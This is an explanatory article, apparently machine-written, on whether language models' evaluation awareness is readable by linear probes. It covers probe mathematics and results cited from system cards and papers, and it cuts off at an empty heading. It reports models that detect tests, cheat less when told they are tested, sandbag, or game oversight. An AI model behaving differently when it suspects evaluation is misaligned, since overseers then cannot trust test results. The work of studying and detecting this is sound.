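# Is evaluation awareness a single linear direction in language models? The case for and against non-linear probes

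## Evaluation awareness and how a linear probe reads it

Evaluation awareness is a language model's ability to distinguish tests from real use, whether or not it says so. Developers and outside evaluators test a model with benchmark questions, simulated office work or staged opportunities to deceive someone, and infer from its responses how it will behave with real users. This inference holds only if the model responds to tests as it would to real use. A model that can tell the two apart might behave well only when tested. It might also sandbag, meaning underperform on purpose, for instance to look less dangerous than it is.

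Researchers mostly use linear probes to look for evaluation awareness inside models. These are simple classifiers that score a model's internal state along a single direction. Researchers disagree about whether a single direction is enough.

### Information, statements and behaviour

People use "evaluation awareness" to mean three different things. A model may carry internal information that separates test prompts from ordinary ones. It may write that it suspects a test, either in its answer or in its chain of thought, the reasoning text it produces before answering. Or it may act differently because it suspects a test. These can occur separately. For example, a model can carry the information without using it, or change its behaviour without mentioning tests.

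Statements of evaluation awareness are the easiest sign of it to count. Apollo Research, a group that tests models for strategic deception, examined GPT-6 Astra before its release in September 2026. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Apollo found that the model's reasoning expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for the older GPT-5.5 at the same setting. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 50.6% at the maximum setting. Apollo saw little misbehaviour, but because of these rates and its short testing time, it did not treat that as substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. OpenAI's November card for GPT-6.2 Astra, as summarised by Mowshowitz in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), reports that the new model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra.

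Whether a model acts on its awareness of a test is harder to establish. OpenAI uses "verbalized metagaming" for reasoning in the chain of thought about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. It uses "oversight gaming" for cases where the model also acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines what the test result was supposed to mean. A second model reads the chain of thought to judge whether this happened, but OpenAI concedes that such a judgement does not establish that the reasoning caused the behaviour.

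An experiment can give better evidence of cause. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports two days of work that its author calls very tentative. The experiment added one line to the prompt of a honeypot (a test that offers a tempting chance to misbehave), stating that the environment belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour. With that line, the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. So Fable 5.2 behaves differently when it is told that it is in a test. The comparison does not show whether it would have worked that out unaided.

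Anthropic has also looked for evaluation awareness in the internals of Claude Mythos 5.2, which *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes as the same underlying model as Fable. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of automated audits, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. Scores of 2 to 5 cover both weak evidence of awareness and awareness that is unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or more means that the internal readouts link the awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, up from 36% for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and criticises the system card for giving almost no information about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

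Models often write down their suspicion that they are being tested, but not always, so researchers also look for it inside the model. One of OpenAI's checks shows the problem with relying on written suspicions. The company replayed 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra drew 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour. Its reasoning also showed evaluation awareness more often, in 9.6% of runs against 2.8% for Sol, so it may have behaved better only because it suspected a test. OpenAI therefore excluded every task on which either model had voiced such a suspicion, and Astra still drew about 57% fewer flags. But this filter detects only the awareness that a model puts into words, so it misses unverbalised awareness, which affects a model without appearing in its written reasoning or answer.

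Asking the model directly does not help much either, because a question such as "Does this look like a test?" itself suggests a test, as Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) note in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They instead examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, a mechanism called attention moves information from earlier tokens to later ones, so the vector at the end of a prompt can reflect the whole prompt. Each layer adds an update to the vector it receives, and the running total is called the residual stream.

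An activation is the vector for one token at one layer. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the openly downloadable Meta model that Nguyen and colleagues studied, has 80 layers, and each activation in its residual stream has 8,192 numbers. Each activation is therefore a point in a space with 8,192 axes. A direction in that space is a vector of length one. Projecting an activation onto a direction means multiplying the two vectors coordinate by coordinate and adding up the products. The result is a single number that measures how far the point lies along that direction.

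Using a linear probe assumes that the language model's activations lie further along some direction for test prompts than for ordinary ones. The probe consists only of that direction and a cut-off, and building it doesn't change the model.

### Building a difference-of-means probe

Training a probe begins with contrastive pairs, which are texts that match except in the property of interest. In the 203-entry training set that Nguyen and colleagues call Simple Contrastive, both texts in a pair ask the model whether it is aware of being evaluated and offer "Yes" and "No" as lettered choices. The assistant's answer is the letter for "Yes" in one text and the letter for "No" in the other. The researchers run both texts through the model and record the activations at the answer. They also balance the letters (A) and (B) across the set, since otherwise the probe could measure the difference between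 the letters.

Next they average. Write μ₁ for the mean activation of the testing class at some layer and μ₀ for the mean of the deployment class. Whatever the classes share, such as the topic or the multiple-choice format, contributes equally to both means and drops out on subtraction. Dividing by the length of the difference leaves a unit vector, the probe direction w:

w = (μ₁ − μ₀) / ‖μ₁ − μ₀‖

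To score a new prompt with T tokens, whose activations at that layer are h₁ to h_T, one projects every token onto w and takes the average:

s = (1/T) · (w·h₁ + w·h₂ + … + w·h_T)

To illustrate the arithmetic with two coordinates instead of 8,192, suppose the testing mean is (4, 3) and the deployment mean is (1, −1). Dividing their difference, (3, 4), by its length, 5, gives w = (0.6, 0.8). A prompt of two tokens with activations (2, 1) and (5, 0) has projections of 2.0 and 3.0, so its score is their average, 2.5. The class means project to 4.8 and −0.2, so a cut-off halfway between them, at 2.3, would put this prompt just on the testing side.

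Because the score is linear, averaging the projections gives the same number as projecting the average activation. The probe therefore doesn't account for the order of the tokens, and averaging dilutes the signal from one strongly test-like phrase in a long, otherwise ordinary prompt. The direction also comes from answer tokens in a stylised question about evaluation, but the researchers apply it to every token of prompts that contain no such question. These settings differ considerably, so the probe can fail on the new prompts even if the model represents the distinction between test and ordinary prompts perfectly well.

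Finally, Nguyen and colleagues chose the threshold that maximises Youden's J on one dataset and used it unchanged on all the others. J is sensitivity (the share of testing prompts that the probe flags) plus specificity (the share of deployment prompts that it doesn't flag) minus one, so a probe that flags at random has a J of zero.

Researchers usually measure a probe's quality by its AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which doesn't require a threshold. AUROC is the probability that a random positive example, here a testing prompt, scores above a random negative one. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1.0. Nguyen and colleagues built 480 probes, one for each combination of six sets of training contrasts and 80 layers, and for each set they kept the layer with the highest AUROC.

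Logistic regression is another way to find a linear probe's direction. It models the probability that an activation h belongs to the testing class as 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)), where w is the vector of weights and b is a constant, and adjusts w and b until the predicted probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible. Unlike difference of means, it can give less weight to coordinates that vary widely within both classes. But with thousands of coordinates and a few hundred examples, it can easily fit chance patterns in the training set.

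Researchers in this literature also use steering and sparse autoencoders. Steering means adding a multiple of a direction to the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. This tests whether the model uses the information a probe finds, since a good AUROC shows only that the information is present. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a very large dictionary. Researchers call these directions features and label them by the texts that activate them. Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to specify a concept in advance, but its dictionary may not contain a feature for the concept one wants. From such a dictionary for Llama-3.3-70B, Nguyen and colleagues picked five features as relevant to sandbagging, deception or evaluation awareness. One of them was labelled "Testing and verification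 phases in software development discussions", which is a different concept from suspecting that one is being tested.

### The SAD stages_oversight items

Most of these scores are based on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which Laine and colleagues published in 2024 to measure what language models know about themselves and their circumstances. Its stages_oversight part has 400 prompts, each labeled "testing" or "deployment". In the original format, the model sees a prompt and chooses between two lettered answers to say whether the prompt more likely comes from testing or from deployment.

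The sample prompt that Nguyen and colleagues print is a request for a lecture on the critical path method, a technique for scheduling projects. They don't label it, but it reads like something a user would type. By contrast, a problem from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark they use elsewhere as evaluation data, describes a girl who sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and asks how many she sold altogether. The tidy quantities and single checkable answer mark it as an exercise rather than a question someone needs answered.

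Nguyen and colleagues used SAD items both to train probes and to score them. For training, they took 280 items, with the question and the lettered choices, and built two probes. One contrasts activations at correct and incorrect answers, and the other contrasts activations at the answers "testing" and "deployment". For scoring, they presented the items as bare prompts, without the question, which would reveal what the item is about. They also used SAD to choose each probe's layer and set its threshold. A probe's AUROC on SAD is therefore somewhat inflated, since it is the best of 80 attempts on the same items.

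The contrast is also narrow. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that distinguishing benchmark entries from user queries "merely scratches the surface" of the cases that worry safety researchers, such as a long coding task with a planted opportunity for sabotage.

### The doubt about linear probes

Nguyen and colleagues found that their probes worked well enough to suggest that evaluation awareness occupies a "relatively linear subspace" in the model's early layers. In their limitations section, however, they write that linear probes "may not capture the full complexity of evaluation awareness" because the feature, like others in language models, "may not be strictly one-dimensionally linear", meaning that its value may not be stored as a position along a single direction. They cite work on other features to support this but don't measure it themselves.

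They also worry that static probes are poorly suited to a blurred boundary between test and use. Some deployed systems are continuously monitored and evaluated, so a prompt from such a system is in a sense both. The paper presents this problem alongside the first, but the two are separate. A non-linear probe would not solve this one, because its boundary is also fixed at training time and changing the boundary's shape cannot supply a correct label for a prompt that has none.

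For future work, they first suggest other linear methods, including logistic regression and principal component analysis (which finds the directions along which activations vary most), and then say that non-linear probes are worth exploring. This order is sensible because a difference of means may score poorly only because it gives a poor direction.

There are four competing views. The first is that a single direction is enough to detect evaluation awareness. The second is that evaluation awareness consists of several signals that need several directions, each of which a linear probe can read. The third is that probes fail because their training prompts teach them the wrong thing, whether or not the probe is linear. The fourth is that the representation is non-linear, so no weighted sum of an activation's coordinates can recover it.

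## What "one-dimensionally linear" means, and when a linear probe must fail

The phrase "one-dimensionally linear" combines two conditions: that a feature has a single dimension, and that the model stores it linearly. Evaluation awareness could violate either condition and a linear probe might still detect it. Four claims need to be kept apart:

- The feature lies on one direction. The model adds a multiple z of a fixed vector a to the activation, and z is the feature's value.
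- The feature fills a flat subspace of several dimensions. The model adds a combination such as z₁a₁ + z₂a₂, so it takes two or more numbers to give the feature's value.
- The model stores the feature in a form from which no weighted sum of coordinates recovers its value. The value might be a position on a curve, or the size of a projection regardless of its sign.
- A linear probe can read a particular yes/no label. Some weighted sum of the coordinates comes out higher for the "yes" activations than for the "no" activations.

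Nguyen and colleagues doubt only that evaluation awareness lies along a single direction. Their doubt does not imply that a non-linear probe is necessary, which would be true only if no linear probe could distinguish testing from deployment.

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah also distinguishes "one-dimensional" from "linear", and admits that an earlier definition by the same research group conflated the two. He calls a representation linear if features combine by adding their vectors and scaling up a feature's vector makes the feature stronger. A feature with several dimensions can meet both conditions. Olah expects that most interpretability methods would need little change if such features were found, but that a failure of linearity would reopen many questions.

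There is also no general answer for all features. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim of linearity is testable only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. It defines a feature as linearly represented if a weighted sum of the model's activations, plus a constant, predicts the feature with an average error below a tolerance set in advance. A curved representation of one feature therefore refutes the view that models store everything along straight directions, but it doesn't show how Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct stores evaluation awareness.

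### How a model writes a feature and how a probe reads it

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) distinguishes linear representation from linear accessibility. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by the value of its feature. Linear accessibility means that each feature has a probe vector whose dot product with the activation gives the feature's value, up to a small error. A feature's probe vector can differ from its vector in the sum.

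Their example uses two features, "cat" and "happy". Suppose the model represents cat along (1, 0) and happy along (1, 1). A text with a cat value of 3 and a happy value of 2 has the activation 3·(1, 0) + 2·(1, 1) = (5, 2). Projecting this onto the cat vector gives 5 instead of 3, because the happy feature adds 2. The probe vector (1, −1) gives the correct value, 5 − 2 = 3, because it is perpendicular to the happy vector, so the happy value doesn't affect the result.

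Sometimes no such probe vector exists, even though the model writes every feature linearly. For example, a model might write three features, A, B and C, along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (½, ½), with at most one active at a time. The activation for C is the midpoint between those for A and B. A linear score at a midpoint is the average of the scores at the two ends, so it can't exceed both, and no linear probe can single out C. The product of the two coordinates can single out C, because it is ¼ when C is active and 0 otherwise.

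A linear decoder can fail to recover features that a non-linear decoder can recover when a model packs many features into few dimensions. If at most k of m features are active at once, a non-linear decoder needs only on the order of k·log(m/k) dimensions to recover them. Garg and colleagues prove that a linear decoder needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, and that on the order of k²·log m is enough.

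Adding a constant to a probe's weighted sum, or applying an increasing function such as the logistic curve in logistic regression, does not change its AUROC. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, which stays the same. A probe whose only non-linearity is an increasing function applied to its final score is therefore not non-linear in any useful sense.

### Labels that depend on a sum or a product

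Suppose a model records two signals, x and y, about each prompt. x is +1 if the prompt has the format of an exam question and −1 otherwise, and y is +1 if the details look invented and −1 otherwise. Each prompt then falls on one of the four points (±1, ±1), which we assume are equally common. This hypothetical form of evaluation awareness is two-dimensional.

A linear probe can still predict any label that depends on whether the sum x + y is large enough. "Both signals are present" means that x + y exceeds 1, and "at least one is present" means that it exceeds −1. The score x + y gives an AUROC of 1.0 for both labels. A straight line can produce fourteen of the sixteen ways to label the four corners "yes" or "no", counting the two that give every corner the same label.

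The two exceptions depend on the product xy. Suppose a prompt is positive when the signals agree, so (1, 1) and (−1, −1) are positive and the other two corners are negative. Any linear score w₁x + w₂y gives the positives values p and −p, and the negatives values q and −q. If p is larger in size, one positive scores above both negatives and the other scores below both. If q is larger, each positive scores above one negative and below the other. In both cases, a positive scores higher in two of the four comparisons, and ties don't change the total, so every linear probe has an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A probe that multiplies x by y gives the positives +1 and the negatives −1, for an AUROC of 1.0.

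Accuracy can hide this failure. The rule "positive if x + y exceeds 1" is right on three of the four corners, so a linear probe can reach 75% accuracy on a label that it can't rank better than chance. One commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a post about linear probes on Meta's LLaMA-2-13B, tried to replicate its result on another model. XOR, or "exclusive or", is true when exactly one of two things is true, so it is a product label. The commenter used the XOR of the name placed before an Amazon review (Alice or Bob) and the review's sentiment. Linear probes reached over 90% accuracy on each feature but at most 75% on their XOR. As another commenter noted, a probe can get about 75% by computing a plain "or", so the replication is weak evidence that the XOR is linearly readable in that model.

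A linear probe can succeed, however, if the model computes xy and writes it along a third direction. The four points then become (x, y, xy), and a probe along the new axis reads the product perfectly. A commenter on *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features* suggests that this may happen by accident, because a model writes one feature slightly differently when another is present. Any systematic difference adds a small vector that depends on the combination of features, and a probe can pick it up. The proof that a linear probe fails on four points in a plane therefore applies only to those two coordinates, and an activation with 8,192 coordinates may also contain one for the product.

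A product label once led researchers to call a linear representation non-linear. OthelloGPT is a small language model trained on sequences of moves in the board game Othello. Earlier work had found that non-linear probes could read the colour of each square's disc from its activations but linear probes could not, and had concluded that the model stores the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, changed the label instead of the probe. They asked whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. In the last layer they report, the accuracies were:

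| Probe | Label | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Black, white or empty | 74.4% |
| Non-linear | Black, white or empty | 98.3% |
| Linear | Mine, yours or empty | 99.5% |

The model has to track whether a disc belongs to the player to move ("mine") and whose turn it is. If black is to move, "mine" means black, and if white is to move, it means white. With each variable coded as +1 or −1, the disc's colour is their product. The non-linear probe had to compute that product because the researchers labelled discs by colour.

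Nanda and colleagues then tested whether the model uses the linear version by adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to its activations to flip a disc. After this edit, the model's predicted legal moves had an average of 0.10 errors when checked against the altered board, compared with 2.72 without the edit and 0.12 for an earlier, more complicated edit based on the non-linear probe. "Testing or deployment" is also a label that researchers chose. If a non-linear probe predicts this label better than a linear one, the model may still represent a closely related distinction linearly.

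### A feature stored by magnitude

A feature can be stored non-linearly in a single dimension. Suppose the positives are at −2 and 2 on one axis and the negatives are at −1 and 1. The only linear score is the position, apart from reversing or rescaling it. The positive at 2 scores above both negatives and the positive at −2 scores below both, so the AUROC is 0.5. Squaring the position gives 4 for the positives and 1 for the negatives, which raises the AUROC to 1.0. This is the reverse of the two-signal example with a sum, because here the feature has one dimension and a linear probe does no better than chance.

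A small text classifier stores a feature in this way. BlueDot, an organisation that teaches AI safety, set it as an interpretability puzzle. The network turns a short text into 384 numbers and predicts eight yes/no properties, including whether the text is a question, mentions food or mentions a country. At its second layer, where an activation has 64 numbers, linear probes score an AUROC of at least 0.995 for seven of the properties. For "country", a linear probe scores 0.487, but a small neural network scores 0.987.

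The network represents "country" on the same axis as "food". The sign of a text's position shows whether it mentions food, and the distance from zero shows whether it mentions a country, with texts that do falling closer to zero. Using the positions from the example above, a text that mentions food would sit at 1 if it also mentions a country and at 2 if it doesn't, while a text that doesn't mention food would sit at −1 or −2.

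The square of the projection onto the food direction, with small values counted as a "yes", predicts "country" on its own with an AUROC of 0.976. The length of the whole activation reaches only 0.79, so the signal lies mainly in the size of the projection onto this direction. A correlation between food and country can't explain the result either, because their four combinations are almost equally common, with 368, 386, 381 and 365 texts.

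Researchers can also deliberately train a network to store a feature non-linearly. In a second version of the classifier, training rewarded the network for judging "country" correctly and penalised it whenever a linear classifier could read "country" from two chosen coordinates. The texts that mention a country ended up in two clumps, with the others in a band between them. A linear probe scored 0.519 and a neural network 0.974, so the penalty had made the information unreadable to a linear probe without removing it. Both networks are tiny, and the puzzle was built around a feature that is hard to find, so these results show that this kind of storage is possible but not how common it is in language models.

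### Labels on a circle

A feature whose values lie on a circle needs two dimensions. Its values don't lie along a single direction or fill a flat subspace. Whether a linear probe works depends on which part of the circle the label covers.

Suppose points lie evenly around a circle of radius 1, and those within 60° of the rightmost point are positive. Every positive then has a horizontal coordinate of at least 0.5, the cosine of 60°, and every negative has a smaller one. The horizontal coordinate is therefore a linear score with an AUROC of 1.0. A linear score can do this for any single arc, because one straight line can separate the arc from the rest of the circle.

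If we now divide the circle into four quarters along the axes and label the top right and bottom left positive, every point has the same label as the point directly opposite. Replacing each point with its opposite therefore leaves both classes unchanged but reverses the order of every linear score. The AUROC stays the same when the order is reversed, so it must be 0.5. The product of the coordinates is positive in the two positive quarters and negative in the other two, so its AUROC is 1.0.

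Lee and colleagues list the days of the week among the features that some models arrange in a circle. If the seven days are evenly spaced, Tuesday lies at 1 along its own direction and its neighbours lie at about 0.62, so a cut-off of 0.8 picks out Tuesday alone. A linear probe could also detect "weekend", since Saturday and Sunday are adjacent, but it could not separate Tuesday, Thursday and Saturday from the other four days. Olah remarks that a property fixed in advance still corresponds to a direction, even within a multi-dimensional feature. This therefore holds for a single point or a short arc, but not for every set of points that a researcher might group under one label.

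### Equal class means

The product, the square and the alternating quarters defeat linear probes for a common reason: the two classes have the same mean. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from a model's activations, contains a proof that this condition is exact. No linear predictor can improve on a constant guess, under any convex loss, if and only if every class has the same mean activation. (A loss measures how bad a prediction is. It is convex if the loss at an average of two predictions is never more than the average of their two losses, as with the loss that logistic regression minimises.)

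One half of the proof follows from the convexity of the loss. The average of a linear score over a class equals the score of the class mean, so by convexity the average loss over the class is at least the loss at that score. If all the classes share a mean, they also share that score, and predicting it for every input does at least as well as the probe. A difference-of-means probe also fails, because μ₁ − μ₀ is zero and defines no direction. In a finite sample the difference is rarely exactly zero, but the direction it gives is noise.

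The theorem concerns loss, and AUROC can behave a little differently. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of hiding sensitive attributes in medical-image data, points out that a linear score can have an AUROC other than 0.5 even when the class means are equal. An example is a circle divided into six arcs that alternate between the two classes. Both classes have their mean at the centre, yet the direction through the middle of a positive arc ranks a random positive above a random negative five times in nine, for an AUROC of about 0.56. The best-fitting logistic probe would still give every point the same score, and so an AUROC of 0.5.

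Linear probes partly succeed at detecting evaluation awareness, at least on the standard items. Nguyen and colleagues' best difference-of-means probe reached an AUROC of 0.829 on SAD stages_oversight, while random directions averaged about 0.52. The argument for a non-linear probe therefore has to be about the gap between 0.829 and 1.0.

### A poor linear probe can look like non-linearity

Suppose the mean of the testing class exceeds the mean of the deployment class by 2 on each of two coordinates. Within each class, the coordinates are independent and normally distributed, with variances of 1 and 100. The second coordinate might track the topic of the prompt, which varies widely for reasons unrelated to testing.

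For bell-shaped scores with equal spread in both classes, the AUROC is Φ(D/√2), where D is the gap between the two mean scores divided by the standard deviation within a class, and Φ(t) is the share of a standard bell curve below t. The difference-of-means probe weights the coordinates equally, so its score is x + y up to scale. The gap is 4 and the variance is 1 + 100 = 101, so D is about 0.40 and the AUROC is about 0.61.

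A better probe is also linear and uses the same class means, but it divides each coordinate's mean difference by that coordinate's variance. The weights become 2/1 = 2 and 2/100 = 0.02, so the noisy coordinate contributes little. The gap is now 2·2 + 0.02·2 = 4.04, and the variance is 4·1 + 0.0004·100 = 4.04, so D is about 2.01 and the AUROC is about 0.92.

This correction is called linear discriminant analysis. With Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how much the coordinates vary within a class and how they vary together, its direction is

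w = Σ⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

*A Language Model's Guide Through Latent Space* (2024) notes that the corrected direction reduces to the difference of means when the activations vary equally in every direction. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) states that if both classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, no score, linear or not, has a higher AUROC than the corrected direction. Logistic regression also finds this direction, given enough data.

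So a neural network trained on the example above could at best raise the AUROC from the difference-of-means probe's 0.61 to 0.92. Someone who compared only these two probes might take the gain of 0.31 as proof of a non-linear representation, although the example contains nothing non-linear. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) cites a recent argument that some reported gains from non-linear probes arise this way, and that estimating the covariance more carefully recovers much of the gap.

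Estimating the covariance is hard with so many coordinates. Suppose the true variance is 1 in every direction and there are four times as many examples as coordinates (32,768 examples for Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct). The estimated variances along the sample's principal components would still range from about 0.25 to 2.25. Dividing by them exaggerates the directions that happened to vary little in the sample. With fewer examples than coordinates, as in the training sets for evaluation awareness, some estimated variances are zero and the division is impossible.

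The usual remedy is shrinkage, which adds a constant to every variance before dividing. Adding 10 in the example gives weights in the ratio 10 to 1 and an AUROC of about 0.86. With a very large constant, the weights approach the direction of the difference of means. A fair linear baseline therefore needs a well-chosen amount of shrinkage, or a comparable penalty on the weights in logistic regression.

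The example exaggerates what happens in at least one real model. *How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) uses three linear methods to predict whether Llama-3.1-8B will obey the user or the system prompt when their instructions conflict. On a scale from 0 (perpendicular) to 1 (parallel), the difference-of-means direction scores 0.022 against its covariance-corrected version and 0.069 against the logistic regression direction, yet all three separate the two classes cleanly. A difference-of-means direction can therefore work well even when it is far from the corrected one, and only a direct comparison shows whether the correction matters.

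In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found that difference-of-means probes classified true and false statements about as accurately as logistic regression, and that the difference-of-means directions had more influence on the model's output. The distinction between writing and reading explains how both kinds of direction can be useful. In the cat example, if happiness is equally common in texts with and without cats, the difference between the two groups' means is the writing vector (1, 0), which is the natural one to add when steering. Correcting for the variation that happiness causes turns this vector towards the reading vector (1, −1), which is the better probe.

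The 0.829 that Nguyen and colleagues report comes from an uncorrected difference of means, so it is a lower bound on what a single direction can achieve on those items. If a non-linear probe scored 0.90 on them, the gain could come from a curved boundary or from ignoring noisy coordinates. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to train a well-regularised linear probe on the same examples and test both on held-out prompts.

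## The case that one direction is enough

Two kinds of evidence support a single direction. Probes built from as few as 16 pairs of stylised prompts rank tests above ordinary use in many models, even when the tests look nothing like the training prompts. Pushing a model's activations along such a direction also changes what the model writes, and sometimes what it does. Both results would be unlikely if models stored evaluation awareness only as a curve or as a product of signals, because a direction fitted to one kind of text would then probably not work on another.

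This view can hold even if the probes' AUROC is imperfect, as long as their errors come from something other than the shape of the representation, such as doubtful labels, a poorly estimated direction or a badly chosen layer.

### Six training sets for Llama-3.3-70B

Of the six training sets that Nguyen and colleagues used, these four gave the highest AUROCs on SAD stages_oversight, each at its best layer:

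| Training set | What the texts ask | Entries | Layer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD, correct against incorrect answers | Does this prompt come from testing or deployment? | 280 | 24 | 0.829 |
| Simple Contrastive | Are you aware that you are being evaluated? | 203 | 23 | 0.816 |
| Truthful Statements | Is this factual statement true? | 612 | 23 | 0.795 |
| Theory of Mind vs ShareGPT | Which of these two texts comes from a test? | 538 | 24 | 0.794 |

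The other two training sets gave worse results. One contrasts the answers "testing" and "deployment" on the SAD items. The other has 157 entries with instructions for the model to choose one harmless sentence if it is being tested and another if it is deployed. The lowest of the six scores was 0.642, at layer 71.

Nguyen and colleagues chose the Simple Contrastive probe for their further experiments because it generalised best to other datasets. They compared its score of 0.816 with three controls. Random directions at the same layer scored 0.517, prompt length 0.584, and the number of special characters 0.598. So the probe detects more than length or punctuation, although other features of the format could contribute. They inferred a "relatively linear subspace" from the success of such a simple yes/no contrast.

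The scores are better evidence that evaluation awareness is linear than that it is one-dimensional. The best probe contrasts correct answers with incorrect ones, and the third-best comes from questions such as whether cells are the complex units of life, which have nothing to do with evaluation. These training sets may all lead to roughly the same direction, or several different directions may each carry part of the signal. The cosines between the probe directions at a common layer would help to distinguish these explanations. (The cosine is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular.) If the cosines were close to 1, all six training sets would have produced nearly the same direction. If they were close to 0, a probe that combined the directions might well score above 0.829, and it would still be linear.

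The transfer to other material is more impressive. Nguyen and colleagues applied the Simple Contrastive probe, with the same threshold, to four sets of prompts that researchers use to test models for deception. The share it classified as tests was 100% for prompts about an automated trader with insider information, 94.2% for prompts that ask a model to hide its abilities, 80.6% for a set of role-playing scenarios and 37.0% for a set called AI Liar. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the last figure is low because the AI Liar prompts are short and resemble real situations. A direction learned from 203 blunt questions about evaluation therefore also responds to long scenarios that contain no such questions.

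Some of the probe's errors may be cases where it matches the model's own classification but not the official label. One prompt that it misclassified as a test comes from a deployment dataset and is a request to find the two non-repeating elements in an array. It reads like a benchmark problem, and the model may well represent it as one. If the model represented 17% of the prompts in each class as belonging to the other class, a probe that read the model's classification perfectly would have an AUROC of only 0.83 against the official labels. Nobody has measured this percentage for the SAD items, but doubtful labels could account for much of the gap between 0.829 and 1.0 without any non-linearity.

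### The same method in other models

*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) applied this kind of probe to four model families and found that its AUROC rose with model size, roughly following a power law. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (2026) disputes the trend. In Qwen 2.5, the best AUROC rises from 0.711 at 0.5 billion parameters to 0.792 at 3 billion, falls to 0.690 at 7 billion, and rises again to 0.730 at 32 billion. In Gemma 2, it falls steadily from 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion.

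A single direction thus carries some signal in all these models, but very little in the largest Gemma 2. That model may distinguish tests from real use less well than the smaller Gemma 2 models do. Another possible explanation is that the difference of means, which most of these probes use without correction, estimates the right direction less accurately in that model.

The blog post *Hidden Evaluation Awareness* compares difference-of-means and logistic regression probes, both trained on Simple Contrastive and scored on SAD stages_oversight. Logistic regression did better at every size of Gemma 4, with the largest gain in the 31-billion-parameter model, and at most sizes of Gemma 3, though not at 27 billion. Both probes are linear, so a better-chosen direction can recover at least part of what difference-of-means probes miss in these models. This is what we would expect if the estimation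 method limits the scores more than the shape of the representation does.

The same post shows how sensitive such scores are to the set-up. When training the probe, Nguyen and colleagues instruct the model to guess whether a text comes from testing or deployment, but they omit the instruction when scoring the probe. Chaudhary and colleagues include it both times. Adding the instruction during training lowered the AUROC for the 1-billion-parameter Gemma 3, but raised it substantially for the 4-billion-parameter version and moved that model's best layer from the first to one near the end. A probe trained with the instruction may be detecting the model's attempt to answer a question about testing, which may differ from the model's state when it isn't asked one. AUROC differences of a few hundredths between papers are therefore weak evidence of how the models represent evaluation awareness.

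*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) provides the broadest recent evidence for a single direction. Heidari and colleagues used 16 pairs of prompts that Hua and colleagues wrote in 2025. The prompts in each pair match except that one presents the situation as real use ("You are talking to a real user") and the other as a test ("You are talking to an AI evaluator"). Heidari and colleagues built difference-of-means probes from the activations at the last token of each prompt, and scored new prompts by their last token alone.

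Heidari and colleagues tested the probes on 100 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, and 100 from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, and repeated the test with ten different samples. The six models came from four families and had between 7 and 49 billion parameters. In each model, the probe's AUROC exceeded 0.7 at the best layer. Random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer, so choosing the best layer after the fact can't explain the result. WildChat and MASK also differ in topic, style and length. Heidari and colleagues reply that their training pairs hold style fixed, so the direction is unlikely to mainly represent style. This is a good reason to trust the direction, but differences in style could still affect the scores.

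One of the six models, Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model based on Llama, is harder to reconcile with the view. Its last token separates the two sources only in the earliest layers. When Heidari and colleagues averaged the projections over all tokens instead, the middle and late layers separated the sources, but in reverse, with an AUROC of about 0.3. They had set the cut-off using mathematics problems and general-knowledge questions as the tests, and the opposite rule fitted MASK. They conclude that the sign of the separation depends on the benchmark.

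If some tests lie on one side of the ordinary prompts along a direction and other tests lie on the other side, no single cut-off along that direction can detect them all, but distance from the ordinary prompts could. This is close to the example of a feature stored by magnitude. However, all the tests might lie on the same side along a different direction, and training a linear probe on both kinds of test would be enough to find it.

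### Stability across training stages

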